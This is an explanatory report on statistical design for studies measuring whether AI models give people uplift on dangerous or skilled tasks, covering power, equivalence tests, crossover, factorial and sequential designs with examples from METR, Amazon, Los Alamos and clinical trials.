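Drug trials use strict significance thresholds to protect patients from useless treatments. For dangerous AI capabilities, Vaccaro and colleagues give priority to detecting real effects, because missing one could contribute to a catastrophe. They recommend 95% power and lenient correction for multiple comparisons, with raw and corrected p-values published side by side. Publishing both would have helped in OpenAI's case, where Marcus complained that the report did not give the p-value behind its main conclusion.

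At 95% power, detecting an effect of 0.5 takes 104 participants per arm, as calculated earlier. With four AI arms and a control, that comes to 520 participants, or 690 with a Bonferroni correction. Detecting an effect of 0.25 would take 832 participants even with only two arms. Cost is one obstacle to samples this large. Another is that every participant in a study of biological threats learns more about them, which is partly why OpenAI kept its sample small.

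A larger target effect, such as the fivefold improvement that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, makes the sample manageable. If 5% of people succeed without AI, detecting a rise to 25% with 95% power takes 77 people per arm, almost exactly the size of the running example. But that study would have only a 55% chance of detecting a threefold improvement and a 22% chance of detecting a doubling. Detecting a doubling with 95% power would take 715 people per arm. A study planned for a fivefold effect is therefore likely to miss a doubling of the number of people who can complete a dangerous task, which may well matter. Testers should set the smallest effect of concern by estimating how much harm it would cause, not by how many people they can recruit.

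Testers can also act on the argument without recruiting more people, by lowering the threshold for significance. Let δ be the expected difference in standard errors if the model does give uplift. If uplift and no uplift are equally likely beforehand, and a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

Threshold = δ/2 − ln(10)/δ

With 75 people per arm and an effect of 0.5, δ is 3.06 and the threshold is 0.78 standard errors, far below the usual 1.96. Power would be 99%, and a harmless model would raise a false alarm 22% of the time. With five arms of 30, δ is 1.94 and the threshold is −0.22, so the testers would treat a model as dangerous even if its users did slightly worse than the control arm. The study would rarely change the decision, because data from such small arms are too weak to outweigh the harm of missing a dangerous model.

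*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports an Amazon study that took nearly the opposite approach. It had 527 participants across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. In each domain, about 45 people planned without the model, about 45 with it, and about 45 planned without it on one day and revised their plans with it on another. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had been made with the model's help.

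Amazon counted uplift as material only if at least one measure improved both for people planning from scratch and for people revising. Each improvement had to be significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the measure's scale. Only the radiological domain met this standard.

The rule makes false alarms rare, but it often misses real effects. The comparison for plans written from scratch had about 45 people with the model and 90 without. If the correction covered 20 tests, power to detect an effect of 0.5 would fall from about 78% to 39%, and the comparison for revised plans would also have to succeed. A true improvement of exactly 10% of the scale would fail at least half the time, because chance would push the observed figure below 10%. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, and a measure with that pattern can't meet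 the standard however much the model helps people who start from scratch.

Kelly and colleagues want a stricter threshold for new claims. They also want researchers to choose a single primary outcome in advance and to describe evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of significant or not. This fits reasonably well with what Vaccaro and colleagues want. A p-value of 0.03 can justify precautions without proving that a model gives uplift.

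### Why a non-significant result does not show safety

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a positive result more trustworthy but a negative result less so. Suppose half of the models that testers study give uplift of 0.5 and the rest give none, so any given model has a 50% chance of being harmless before the study. With four AI arms of 30 and no correction, a non-significant result raises that chance to only 65%. With a Bonferroni correction, it rises to only 58%, because the stricter threshold misses more of the models that give uplift. Wason and Robertson found the same pattern in their simulations, especially when most of the treatments worked.

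Testers can deal with this by using an equivalence test. They first set limits, such as 0.5 standard deviations in either direction, and assume that the true effect lies outside them. They then run two one-sided tests, one against each limit, and claim equivalence only if both are significant.

Imagine that the AI arm in the running example scores 0.10 higher than the control arm, with 75 people in each. The standard error is 0.163, so the ordinary test gives 0.10/0.163 = 0.61 standard errors and p = 0.54. That result doesn't show whether the effect is small. For limits of ±0.5, the two equivalence tests give:

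- upper limit: (0.5 − 0.10)/0.163 = 2.45 standard errors, p = 0.007
- lower limit: (0.10 + 0.5)/0.163 = 3.67 standard errors, p = 0.0001

Both p-values are below 5%, so the testers can claim that the effect is smaller than 0.5. With limits of ±0.25, the estimate is only 0.92 standard errors below the upper limit (p = 0.18), so they can't rule out modest uplift. The 90% confidence interval, −0.17 to 0.37, leads to the same conclusions because it lies within ±0.5 but not within ±0.25.

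With this sample, no result could pass at ±0.25, because the interval extends 0.27 either side of the estimate. An 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero would require 275 people per arm. Safety testers mostly care about the upper limit, since a model that makes attackers less effective is not a danger. Testing that limit alone would require 198 per arm, which is still more than the study has.

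A related problem is showing that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. *Recommendations for designing and analysing multi-arm non-inferiority trials* stresses that researchers doing this have to set a suitable margin as well as decide whether to correct for multiple comparisons. Testers have to set the margin before they see the data, or they could widen it until their result passed. The margin also determines what a trial can show. In the eight-week Active Site trial, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which rules out a fivefold improvement but not a doubling.

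Testers can run the ordinary test and the equivalence test on the same comparison without a correction. The true effect can't be both zero and at least 0.5, so at most one of the two conclusions can be a false positive. If the first test in a preset order fails, the study may therefore still be able to show that the toolkit's effect is below a stated limit.

Showing that several models are all safe is harder. With four AI arms of 30 and an upper limit of 0.5, a model with no effect has a 61% chance of passing, but four such models have only a 31% chance of all passing. Non-significant results are much easier to get. Amazon added safeguards after finding uplift in the radiological domain, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up tests. An equivalence test would have been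 stronger evidence that the safeguards worked, because a rule this strict can easily miss remaining uplift.

### Studying how uplift happens

Some researchers think small trials shouldn't test for significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day procedure, five with only the internet and five with the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

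On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four and three. A chemical test then confirmed the intended product for three people with the model and two without. The model group's apparent advantage is therefore one or two people, depending on the outcome. If the model had no effect, a gap at least as large as three against one would still occur about 26% of the time, according to a one-sided exact test.

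Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record where people get stuck, what mistakes they make and how they use the model. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers who used o1 found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work.

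A few people are enough to find problems like these. If a problem affects 30% of users, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five people will run into it. Testers can use these observations to help decide which component comparison is worth running and which step of a task to measure, but not to estimate how much the problem changes the success rate.

The pilot's rule for sample size is less convincing. It sets the number of people in the AI arm at one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the arm needs about 100 people, on the reasoning that testers want to detect successful uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But an attacker's persistence does not determine how often a model helps. Even if uplift did occur in 1% of people, an arm of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such person. Raising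 that chance to 95% would take 299 people.

Variation between people is also a weak reason to give up on testing, since random assignment and larger samples are meant to deal with it. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that nobody currently uses uplift studies for a simple go or no-go decision. Amazon's study is close to a counterexample, because its thresholds helped determine which safeguards the company added before release.

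## Getting more information from each participant

Much of the noise in an uplift study comes from differences in ability between people. Recruiting more participants averages these differences out, but testers can also remove some of this noise through the study's design.

### Crossover designs

In a crossover design, each participant does one task with the AI and another without it, in random order. Testers subtract one of each person's scores from the other and average the differences. The subtraction removes the effect of whatever makes someone good or bad at both tasks.

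The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's two scores. If every score has a variance of 1, the difference between two scores has a variance of 2(1 − ρ), so with N people:

SE = √(2(1 − ρ)/N)

With 150 people and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.082, half what it was with two arms of 75. The modest effect of 0.25 is now 3.06 standard errors, which gives power of 86% instead of 33%. A study with separate arms would need 600 people to reach the same power.

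Part of this gain comes from each participant doing two tasks instead of one. If 300 people split between two arms did one task each, power would be 58%. The rest comes from subtracting one of each person's scores from the other, and it grows with the correlation between the two scores. Power for the crossover is 58% if the scores are uncorrelated and 98% if the correlation is 0.7. Crossovers therefore suit experts, who are hard to recruit and differ from each other more than novices do. If the AI helps some people far more than others, the correlation falls and so does the gain.

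In a study of four models and a control condition, testers can ask each person to work under two of the five conditions or all five. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 and, for the crossovers, uses only within-person differences. "Corrected" again means Bonferroni-corrected.

| Layout for 150 people | Tasks per person | Standard error | Power for 0.5: uncorrected | Power for 0.5: corrected | Power for 0.25: uncorrected | Power for 0.25: corrected |
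|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate arms | 1 | 0.258 | 49% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Two conditions each | 2 | 0.163 | 86% | 71% | 33% | 17% |
| All five conditions each | 5 | 0.082 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 86% | 71% |

Five conditions form ten pairs, so 15 people work under each pair in the second layout. With two tasks per person, the study tests each of four models as precisely as the original two-arm study tested one.

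People get better with practice and worse as they tire, so the order of conditions has to vary between participants. Three conditions have six possible orders, and the testers could assign 25 people to each. Five conditions have 120 possible orders, but ten well-chosen ones are enough to put every condition equally often in each position and equally often right after each of the others. Time is a harder limit, because two conditions on the scale of the Active Site trial would take each person 16 weeks, and five would take 40.

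### Carry-over and matched tasks

Crossover drug trials leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug can clear the body, but a gap doesn't clear knowledge in the same way. Someone who learns a technique from a chatbot on the first task still knows it on the second, when they no longer have the chatbot.

This carry-over makes the AI look less useful. Suppose the AI gives uplift of 0.25 and people who use it first keep the whole benefit afterwards. For the half of participants who use the AI first, the difference between the two tasks disappears, so the average difference falls to 0.125. Power drops back to 33%, and the estimate is half the true effect no matter how many people take part.

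The bias can also go the other way. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that programmers' unaided skills may weaken as they spend more time with AI, which would make the AI seem to help more than it does.

Testing for carry-over helps little, because the test compares the total scores of people who had the AI first with those of people who had it second, so differences between people add noise again. In the running example, the test would have about a 14% chance of detecting carry-over of 0.25. If testers find carry-over, they can analyze only the first task, which turns the study into an ordinary two-arm trial with one task per person.

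Everyone could instead work without the AI first. That prevents the AI from affecting the control task, but then the effect of the AI can't be separated from that of practice. In Amazon's study, for example, the people who revised their plans with the model could have improved just because they had a second day. A fair comparison needs another group that works without the AI both times.

A crossover also needs matched tasks, because nobody can attempt the same task fresh twice. If everyone used the AI on the easier of two tasks, and that task was easier by 0.25, a useless model would appear to give modest uplift. Testers can avoid this by randomly choosing which task each person does with the AI. The tasks should still draw on the same skills, since a person's scores on two unlike tasks will correlate weakly. Crossovers work best for short tasks that teach little, such as answering separate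 questions. They are least suitable for an eight-week course of laboratory work, where learning is most of what participants do.

### METR's developer trial

When tasks are short, testers can randomise many of them within each person. Becker and colleagues did this in METR's first developer trial, in early 2025, with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks. The tasks came from open-source projects that the programmers had worked on for five years on average.

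The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even after the 19% slowdown they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is a result about older tools. The design is still worth studying because it got so much precision from 16 people. The confidence interval given earlier implies that the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect if AI made tasks take 25% longer or 20% less time.

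In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) took the more usual approach of giving 96 Google engineers the same complex task. They estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. If the logarithms of the engineers' times had a standard deviation of 0.5, a two-arm trial of that size would have 80% power to detect a cut of about 25%. METR's trial was at least as precise with a sixth of the people, and covered many different tasks. But its results came from only 16 developers, whom METR found through its own networks and by contacting active contributors to large projects.

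As in Zhang and colleagues' study, more tasks can't average out differences in how much each person benefits from AI. A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose n people each do m tasks, half of them with AI. Let σ be the standard deviation of a person's results from task to task and τ the standard deviation of the true effect from person to person. The variance of the estimated average effect is then:

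Variance = (τ² + 4σ²/m)/n

Adding tasks shrinks only the second term. METR's published interval is consistent with a σ of about 0.62 in log time and a τ of zero. Setting τ to zero is right for a claim about those 16 developers, but a claim about developers in general has to include it. If τ is 0.2, meaning the effect typically varies by about 20% between developers, the standard error rises from 0.079 to 0.094. Becker and colleagues also tried resampling both developers and tasks, which gave somewhat wider intervals.

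Ten times as many tasks from the same 16 people would reduce the standard error from 0.094 to 0.056, and no number of tasks from them could bring it below 0.05. Collecting the same total number of tasks from 160 people would reduce it to 0.030.

One of the trial's side results, for developers with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor, shows the danger because it was based on one person. That developer seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told the researchers that they had under-reported their past use and belonged in the group too, and adding their tasks moved the estimate to roughly zero.

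### Why METR changed the design

Randomising tasks within people also requires them to be willing to do any task with or without AI. This was only a minor concern in the first trial, where developers accidentally left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it. But one developer said afterwards that working without AI on half of the tasks would be a reason not to take part again.

The problem had grown by METR's second study, which began in August 2025 and collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Some developers held back tasks, and others refused to join. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI, and another admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Among the newly recruited developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

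Extra tasks do not reduce this bias. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on 70% of them and 60% on the rest. The average saving is 25%. If the developer holds back the tasks where AI helps most, the study will estimate a saving of 10%, and a larger study will estimate the same 10% more precisely.

In February 2026, METR set out several alternatives. One was to run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade people to accept either condition. Another was to use a fixed task, as METR later did in its November pilot. METR also plans to use surveys, records of real AI use and tests of AI agents working alone.

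Researchers could also randomise whole developers, so that each person uses AI for every task or for none. That would reduce selection bias in the tasks but make recruitment harder, and METR notes that it has less power. With about 15 tasks per developer and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.4, so the first trial's 246 tasks would provide about as much information as 100 independent ones.

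### Factorial layouts

A factorial study randomises two or more things at once for the same people. In a 2 × 2 version of the running example, half of the participants get a chatbot and, independently, half get a specialised program. This makes four groups of 37 or 38 people, who get neither tool, only the chatbot, only the program, or both.

To measure the chatbot's effect, testers compare all 75 people who have it with all 75 who don't, and they do the same for the program. *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently* calls this an analysis "at the margins". Each comparison uses all 150 people, so the power to detect an effect of 0.5 is 86% for both tools. Splitting the same people into three separate arms of 50 would give 71%.

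The saving depends on the tools not interacting, meaning that the chatbot helps equally with and without the program. Testing for an interaction means calculating the chatbot's effect among people with the program and among people without it, then subtracting one from the other. The result includes chance variation from all four groups, so its standard error is √(4/37.5), or 0.327, twice that of a main effect.

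An interaction of 0.5 therefore needs four times as many people as a main effect of 0.5, and an interaction of 0.25 needs 16 times as many. At 80% power, that is about 125 people for the main effect, 500 for the interaction of 0.5 and 2,000 for the interaction of 0.25. With 150 people, power is 33% for an interaction of 0.5 and 12% for one of 0.25. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same pattern for a main effect of 0.3, where detecting an interaction of 0.6 takes 664 people, one of 0.3 takes 2,656, and one of 0.15 takes 10,624.

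The statistician Andrew Gelman derives the larger multiple in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect, and Gelman assumes it is half as large, so the sample must be 4², or 16, times as large. The assumption is reasonable when a treatment's effect is fairly stable across groups, such as 0.625 in one and 0.375 in another. If the effects were 0.75 and 0.25, the interaction would be as large as the average effect and the multiple would be four. If they were 1.0 and zero, the interaction would be twice the average effect and the multiple would be one.

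The multiples also depend on how a main effect is defined. Gelman averages over everyone, but some researchers mean the effect in a baseline group, such as people without the program. That effect is harder to estimate because it uses only half of the sample, so the multiples fall to two and eight.

*Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* warns that researchers usually can't rule out interactions in advance. It suggests choosing treatments that work in different ways or at different times. Two chatbots don't meet that condition. Even a chatbot and a specialised program may solve the same problem for the user, so having both may add little.

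Suppose the chatbot and the program each give uplift of 0.5 alone and 0.6 together. The chatbot then adds 0.5 for people without the program and 0.1 for people with it, an average of 0.3. Power for the chatbot's main effect is 45%, lower than the 71% that three separate arms would give.

With four chatbots, the loss can be much larger. Testers might switch each chatbot on or off at random for each participant, hoping to compare 75 people who have it with 75 who don't. If any one chatbot gives the full 0.5 and adding others gives no further benefit, each chatbot helps only the one person in eight who has none of the other three. Its main effect is then 0.06, and the study has about a 7% chance of detecting it. With five separate arms, the chance would be 49%.

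Interactions can also produce false findings. Suppose a chatbot adds 0.6 for people who have the program and nothing for people who don't. The main effect is again 0.3, so the study has a 45% chance of reporting that the chatbot helps, which is false for people without the program.

Economists have often ignored this risk. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) reviewed 27 factorial experiments in five leading economics journals. Nineteen left interactions out of the analysis, and more than half of their results were no longer statistically significant once the interactions were included.

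That doesn't mean more than half were false. Including the interaction turns the test of the chatbot into a comparison of 37 people with 37, which lowers power for an effect of 0.5 from 86% to 58%. So at least a third of the significant results would lose significance even if every effect were real and there were no interactions. But the original results were less certain than reported, unless there were good grounds for assuming that the treatments worked independently.

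*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) shows that, when outcomes are yes-or-no, the power to detect one treatment's effect depends on how well the other works. This could help an uplift study with few successes. Suppose 5% of people succeed with neither the chatbot nor the program, 10% with only one of them and 20% with both. If half the people in each chatbot condition also have the program, the chatbot raises average success from 7.5% to 15%, and the study has about a 31% chance of detecting that effect. If nobody had the program, the chatbot would raise success from 5% to 10%, and the chance of detecting it would be 21%.

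### Scoring partial progress

The Active Site trial recorded most participants as a "no" on its main outcome, whether they had nearly finished or had never started, whereas a graded score shows how far each participant got.

In the running example, two arms of 75 people have 86% power to detect the medium effect if testers record full scores. If testers record only whether each person passes, power falls to 68% when half of the control arm would pass. It falls to 43% when only 6.6% of the control arm would pass, the rate in the Active Site trial.

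*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* therefore includes an exploratory analysis of how far people got. The researchers divided four tasks into 22 steps, from starting the task to completing it, and recorded the last step that each person reached. The LLM arm was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps. For each task, the researchers also used a statistical model to estimate the probability that people with LLMs tended to get further. These probabilities ranged from 81% to 96%.

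This is better evidence of a benefit than the nine completions in the main outcome could provide, but it is still modest. The model's starting assumptions were weak, so 96% is comparable to a one-sided p-value of about 0.04, and 81% to about 0.19. The 21 steps are also far from independent, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has passed the first three.

A bigger objection is that early progress may not lead to success. The researchers argue that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, which is plausible if they mainly lack time. But some early steps measured activity more than competence. One was requesting any materials, even the wrong ones. People with LLMs made their first requests sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as people in the internet arm.

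Measuring an intermediate milestone can mislead, as the molecular cloning task shows. The researchers had chosen partial success late in the task as the milestone before the trial began. In the LLM arm, 22 people reached the milestone and 12 of them finished. In the internet arm, 18 reached it and 14 finished. Chance could explain both differences, but a trial that measured only the milestone would have favoured the LLM arm, even though more people finished in the internet arm.

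Testers can reduce the problem by choosing steps that are real obstacles and checking in a pilot that people who pass them tend to finish the task. They also need to name the graded score as the main outcome before the trial. If the decision depends on whether novices can complete the whole task, they should also report the completion rate.

### Adjusting for what testers know beforehand

Before the study, testers can also measure something that predicts each participant's outcome, such as their score on a practice task. They then subtract the part of each result predicted by this baseline measure, or covariate, before comparing the arms.

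If the covariate has a correlation of r with the outcome, it accounts for a share r² of the variance. The remaining variance is:

Adjusted variance = (1 − r²) × original variance

A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, so 150 people with the adjustment give as much information as 200 without it. The table applies the formula to the running example.

| Correlation with outcome | Equivalent number of people | One AI arm: power for 0.25 | Four AI arms: power for 0.5, uncorrected | Four AI arms: power for 0.5, corrected |
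|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 33% | 49% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 165 | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 42% | 61% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 234 | 48% | 68% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 417 | 72% | 90% | 77% |

Weak predictors barely improve precision, because the gain depends on the square of their correlation with the outcome. Strong predictors are especially valuable in studies with several arms, because they make every comparison more precise.

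METR's first developer trial had a good covariate. Before the researchers assigned each task to a condition, developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. They were wrong about whether AI would help but fairly good at judging which tasks were long, and their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. Adjusting for forecasts that accurate makes 246 tasks as informative as about 380 without adjustment.

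The forecasts also corrected for a chance imbalance, since the tasks assigned to AI were slightly harder. A simple comparison of average times gave a slowdown of 34%, and adjusting for the forecasts reduced the estimate to 19%.

In the Active Site trial, neither of the obvious covariates, prior biology experience and prior use of LLMs, predicted success at cell culture, so adjusting for them would not have helped. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning did predict success, with the odds 1.91 times as high for each standard deviation higher a participant scored. That is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.3, so adjusting for the score would remove only about a tenth of the variance.

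The researchers gave the reasoning test at the end of the trial, and only 127 people took it. Testers should not adjust for a measure taken that late, because eight weeks with or without AI could change who stays to take the test and how hard they try. Adjusting for the result could then remove part of the AI's effect or introduce a false one. Testers also have to choose the covariate before seeing the outcomes.

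A short practice version of the task, done without AI before assignment, would probably predict the final score better than a questionnaire. If the practice and final scores have a correlation of 0.5, power to detect the modest effect rises to 42%, well short of the crossover's 86%. But participants do the practice task before anyone uses the AI, so this design avoids the carry-over that can ruin a crossover, and each participant needs to do only one full-length task.

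## Sequential designs that stop early, drop arms or add them

The designs so far fix the size of every arm before the study starts. In a sequential design, testers recruit in stages and look at the results between stages. Each planned look is called an interim analysis and has rules for what the testers will do next. They can stop the study once the answer is clear, close arms that are doing badly and send new recruits to the others, or open an arm for a new model.

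### Why extra looks raise false positives

Suppose the testers in the running example compare the two arms after 75 people and again after all 150, and report uplift if either difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the AI has no effect, the first look has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the second raises the total to 8.3%. The total would be 9.75% if the looks were independent, but half the data at the second look come from the first. With five evenly spaced looks, the total is 14%.

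*Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports the same problem in simulations of yes-or-no outcomes, where stopping at the first significant difference gave false positive rates above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four. Testers who finish a study, see a p-value of 0.08 and recruit another 30 people make the same mistake, because they have added an unplanned second look.

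### Stopping boundaries

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article*, McPherson, a statistician, gave doctors a simple table of adjusted thresholds. Two later sets of thresholds, called boundaries, are now standard.

Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look, which is 2.18 standard errors when there are two looks. O'Brien and Fleming's method starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it as data accumulate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives this threshold as a constant divided by the square root of the share of data collected. With two looks the constant is 1.98, so the threshold halfway through is 1.98/√0.5, or 2.80.

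The table shows how one interim look, halfway through a study with 80% power, affects sample size. Sample sizes are percentages of what a study with no interim look would need.

| Method | Threshold halfway | Threshold at the end | Maximum sample | Average sample if the effect is as planned | Average sample if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interim look | None | 1.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
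| Pocock | 2.18 | 2.18 | 111% | 85% | 109% |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 2.80 | 1.98 | 101% | 90% | 101% |

Pocock saves more participants on average than O'Brien-Fleming when the effect is real, but the testers have to be able to recruit 11% more people than a fixed design needs if the study runs to the end. More looks increase both the average saving and the maximum sample size. For three looks and 90% power, *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives Pocock a maximum of 115% of the fixed design's sample size and an average of 72% if the effect is as planned. The maximum for O'Brien-Fleming is under 102%.

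In the running example the testers can't recruit more than 150 people, so they lose some power instead. Power for the medium effect falls from 86% to 83% with Pocock and hardly changes with O'Brien-Fleming. The study has a 49% chance of stopping at 75 people with Pocock and 26% with O'Brien-Fleming. But a study that stops early will usually exaggerate the effect. With 37 or 38 people per arm, the O'Brien-Fleming threshold corresponds to a difference of 0.65, so if the study stops there, its estimate will be at least 0.65 even when the true effect is 0.5.

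Both methods were designed for evenly spaced looks, but recruitment rarely goes to schedule. With alpha-spending, which allows for uneven looks, the testers decide in advance how much of the permitted false positive rate they will have used by the time they have any given share of the data. This determines the threshold at each look. In the three-look example, which uses a one-sided 2.5% test, Pocock's boundary spends 1.1 percentage points at the first look, 0.8 at the second and 0.6 at the third. O'Brien-Fleming spends 0.03, 0.69 and 1.78. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* notes that researchers can change the number and timing of looks during a trial if they have already specified the spending rule. They still shouldn't choose the timing based on the results.

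The boundaries above stop a study only for a large difference, so they save little when the AI gives no uplift. Testers can add a futility rule, which stops the study when success looks unlikely. In the running example, a simple rule is to stop halfway if the AI arm has scored no better than the control arm. That would end half of all studies of a model that gives no uplift at 75 people. It would wrongly end only about 1.5% of studies in which the model gives uplift of 0.5, but 14% of those in which it gives 0.25.

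The choice of stopping boundary can change whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applied several stopping plans to data from a finished trial of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The O'Brien-Fleming plan needed 702 patients and the Pocock plan 838. At the second look, the new treatment seemed to be reducing the rate of relapse or death by 12% or 13%. The trial would have continued under the O'Brien-Fleming plan but stopped for futility under the Pocock plan.

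### Dropping arms partway through

Stopping early is more useful in a study with several models, because closing one arm frees people for the others. A multi-arm multi-stage trial starts with every arm open. At the first interim analysis, the testers compare each arm with the control arm, or rank the arms, and close the weakest. New recruits then go only to the control arm and the remaining arms. The final test uses the data from all stages.

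Suppose the testers in the study with four AI arms first recruit 75 people, 15 for each of the five arms, and wait for all of their scores. They then keep the AI arm with the highest average and divide the other 75 people between that arm and the control arm. Both finish with 52 or 53 people instead of 30. Any of the four models could have reached the final test, so the threshold stays at the Bonferroni level of 2.50 standard errors. The testers could also keep the best two AI arms, which would give each of the three remaining arms 40 people.

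The next table assumes that one model gives uplift and the other three give none. Power here means the chance that the useful model is kept after the first stage and gives a significant result at the end.

| Design for 150 people | 0.5 uplift: useful model survives | 0.5 uplift: power | 0.25 uplift: useful model survives | 0.25 uplift: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five fixed arms of 30 | Always | 29% | Always | 6% |
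| Keep the best two | 95% | 39% | 79% | 8% |
| Keep the best one | 81% | 46% | 54% | 8% |

Power for the medium effect rises from 29% to 46% with no extra participants. The gain comes from larger arms, since the correction is the same in all three designs. Power for the modest effect stays so low that the choice of design makes little difference.

The staged design is more useful to a government that wants to know whether any model gives uplift than to a developer that wants to know whether its own does. If all four models give uplift of 0.5, keeping only the best arm raises the chance of at least one significant result from 57% to 68%. But the other three models never reach the final test, so the chance of a significant result for any given model falls from 29% to 17%.

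Choosing the best arm also introduces a bias. Even if four models are identical, one will lead after the first stage by chance. With 15 people per arm in that stage, this bias adds about 0.08 to the chosen model's final estimate on average. Testers who want an unbiased estimate can report the second stage separately, but its confidence interval will be wider.

### STAMPEDE and RECOVERY

The best-documented trial of this kind, STAMPEDE, tests treatments for prostate cancer. It opened in October 2005 with a control arm and five research arms, and *Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) describes how its first changes went. The interim analyses used failure-free survival, the time until treatment fails, because deaths take longer to accumulate. The table shows the hurdle at each stage as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of failures or deaths in a research arm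 divided by the rate in the control arm, so lower is better.

| Stage | Outcome | Control-arm events that trigger the look | Hazard ratio needed to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure-free survival | 114 | Below 1.00 |
| 2 | Failure-free survival | 215 | Below 0.92 |
| 3 | Failure-free survival | 334 | Below 0.89 |
| 4 | Overall survival | 400 | Final test |

To pass the first interim look, a treatment only has to do better than the control arm, and later looks require a larger benefit. *Celecoxib plus hormone therapy versus hormone therapy alone for hormone-sensitive prostate cancer* explains that the researchers set the power of each look at 95% to avoid dropping a treatment that works. The final test had 90% power on its own, but power across all four stages was 83% because each look added a small chance of dropping an effective treatment. Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues report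 that the control arm recruited two patients for every one in each research arm, close to the 2.2 that the square-root rule gives for five research arms.

The first look, in early 2010, led to no changes. By the second, a year later, the trial had 2,043 patients. Celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, had a hazard ratio of 0.98 but needed 0.92 or lower to continue, so the trial closed both arms that included it in April 2011. Recruitment barely slowed, from 47 patients in the four weeks before the change to 42 in the four weeks after. In November 2011 the trial added an arm for another drug, abiraterone.

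STAMPEDE worked because it was much larger than a typical uplift study. Its two celecoxib arms each had about 300 patients when they closed, twice the total in the running example. If a study of four AI models used STAMPEDE's settings, the first hurdle would need 22 people per arm, or 110 of the 150 participants, to have a 95% probability of keeping a model with uplift of 0.5. The second hurdle would need 44 per arm, or 220 in total. STAMPEDE also took five and a half years to close its first arms, and any AI model would be long out of date by then.

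RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, was much faster. According to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, the trial began recruiting nine days after its researchers submitted the protocol. It first compared usual care with four drugs, including dexamethasone and hydroxychloroquine, and later added treatments such as convalescent plasma. *Study-design in pandemics* reports that it recruited more than 45,000 patients through 177 hospital organisations.

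The speed came from scale and simplicity. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* attributes much of it to minimizing the work of enrolling a patient, so that busy hospitals could take part. An uplift study can't rely on existing staff in the same way. Righetti writes in the essay for METR that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

RECOVERY was one of several such trials. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* counts six, which together had more than 100,000 patients and over $100 million in funding. They added about 50 arms and closed more than half. They showed, among other things, that dexamethasone helped patients and that hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma did not.

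Adding an arm has caused more trouble in smaller trials. *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* reviewed eight trials that added an arm partway through. The change left three of them with too little power for some or all of their main comparisons. STAMPEDE avoided this by adding arms only if recruitment was fast enough. A study with a fixed pool of 150 people can't meet that condition.

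### Adaptive allocation and anytime-valid tests

Response-adaptive allocation is a more gradual way of closing arms. The testers start by giving participants an equal chance of being assigned to each arm, then after each look raise the chances for the arms that are doing well. Doctors like this because more patients get the better treatment. That reason mostly doesn't apply to an uplift study, where participants don't particularly benefit from being in the AI arm.

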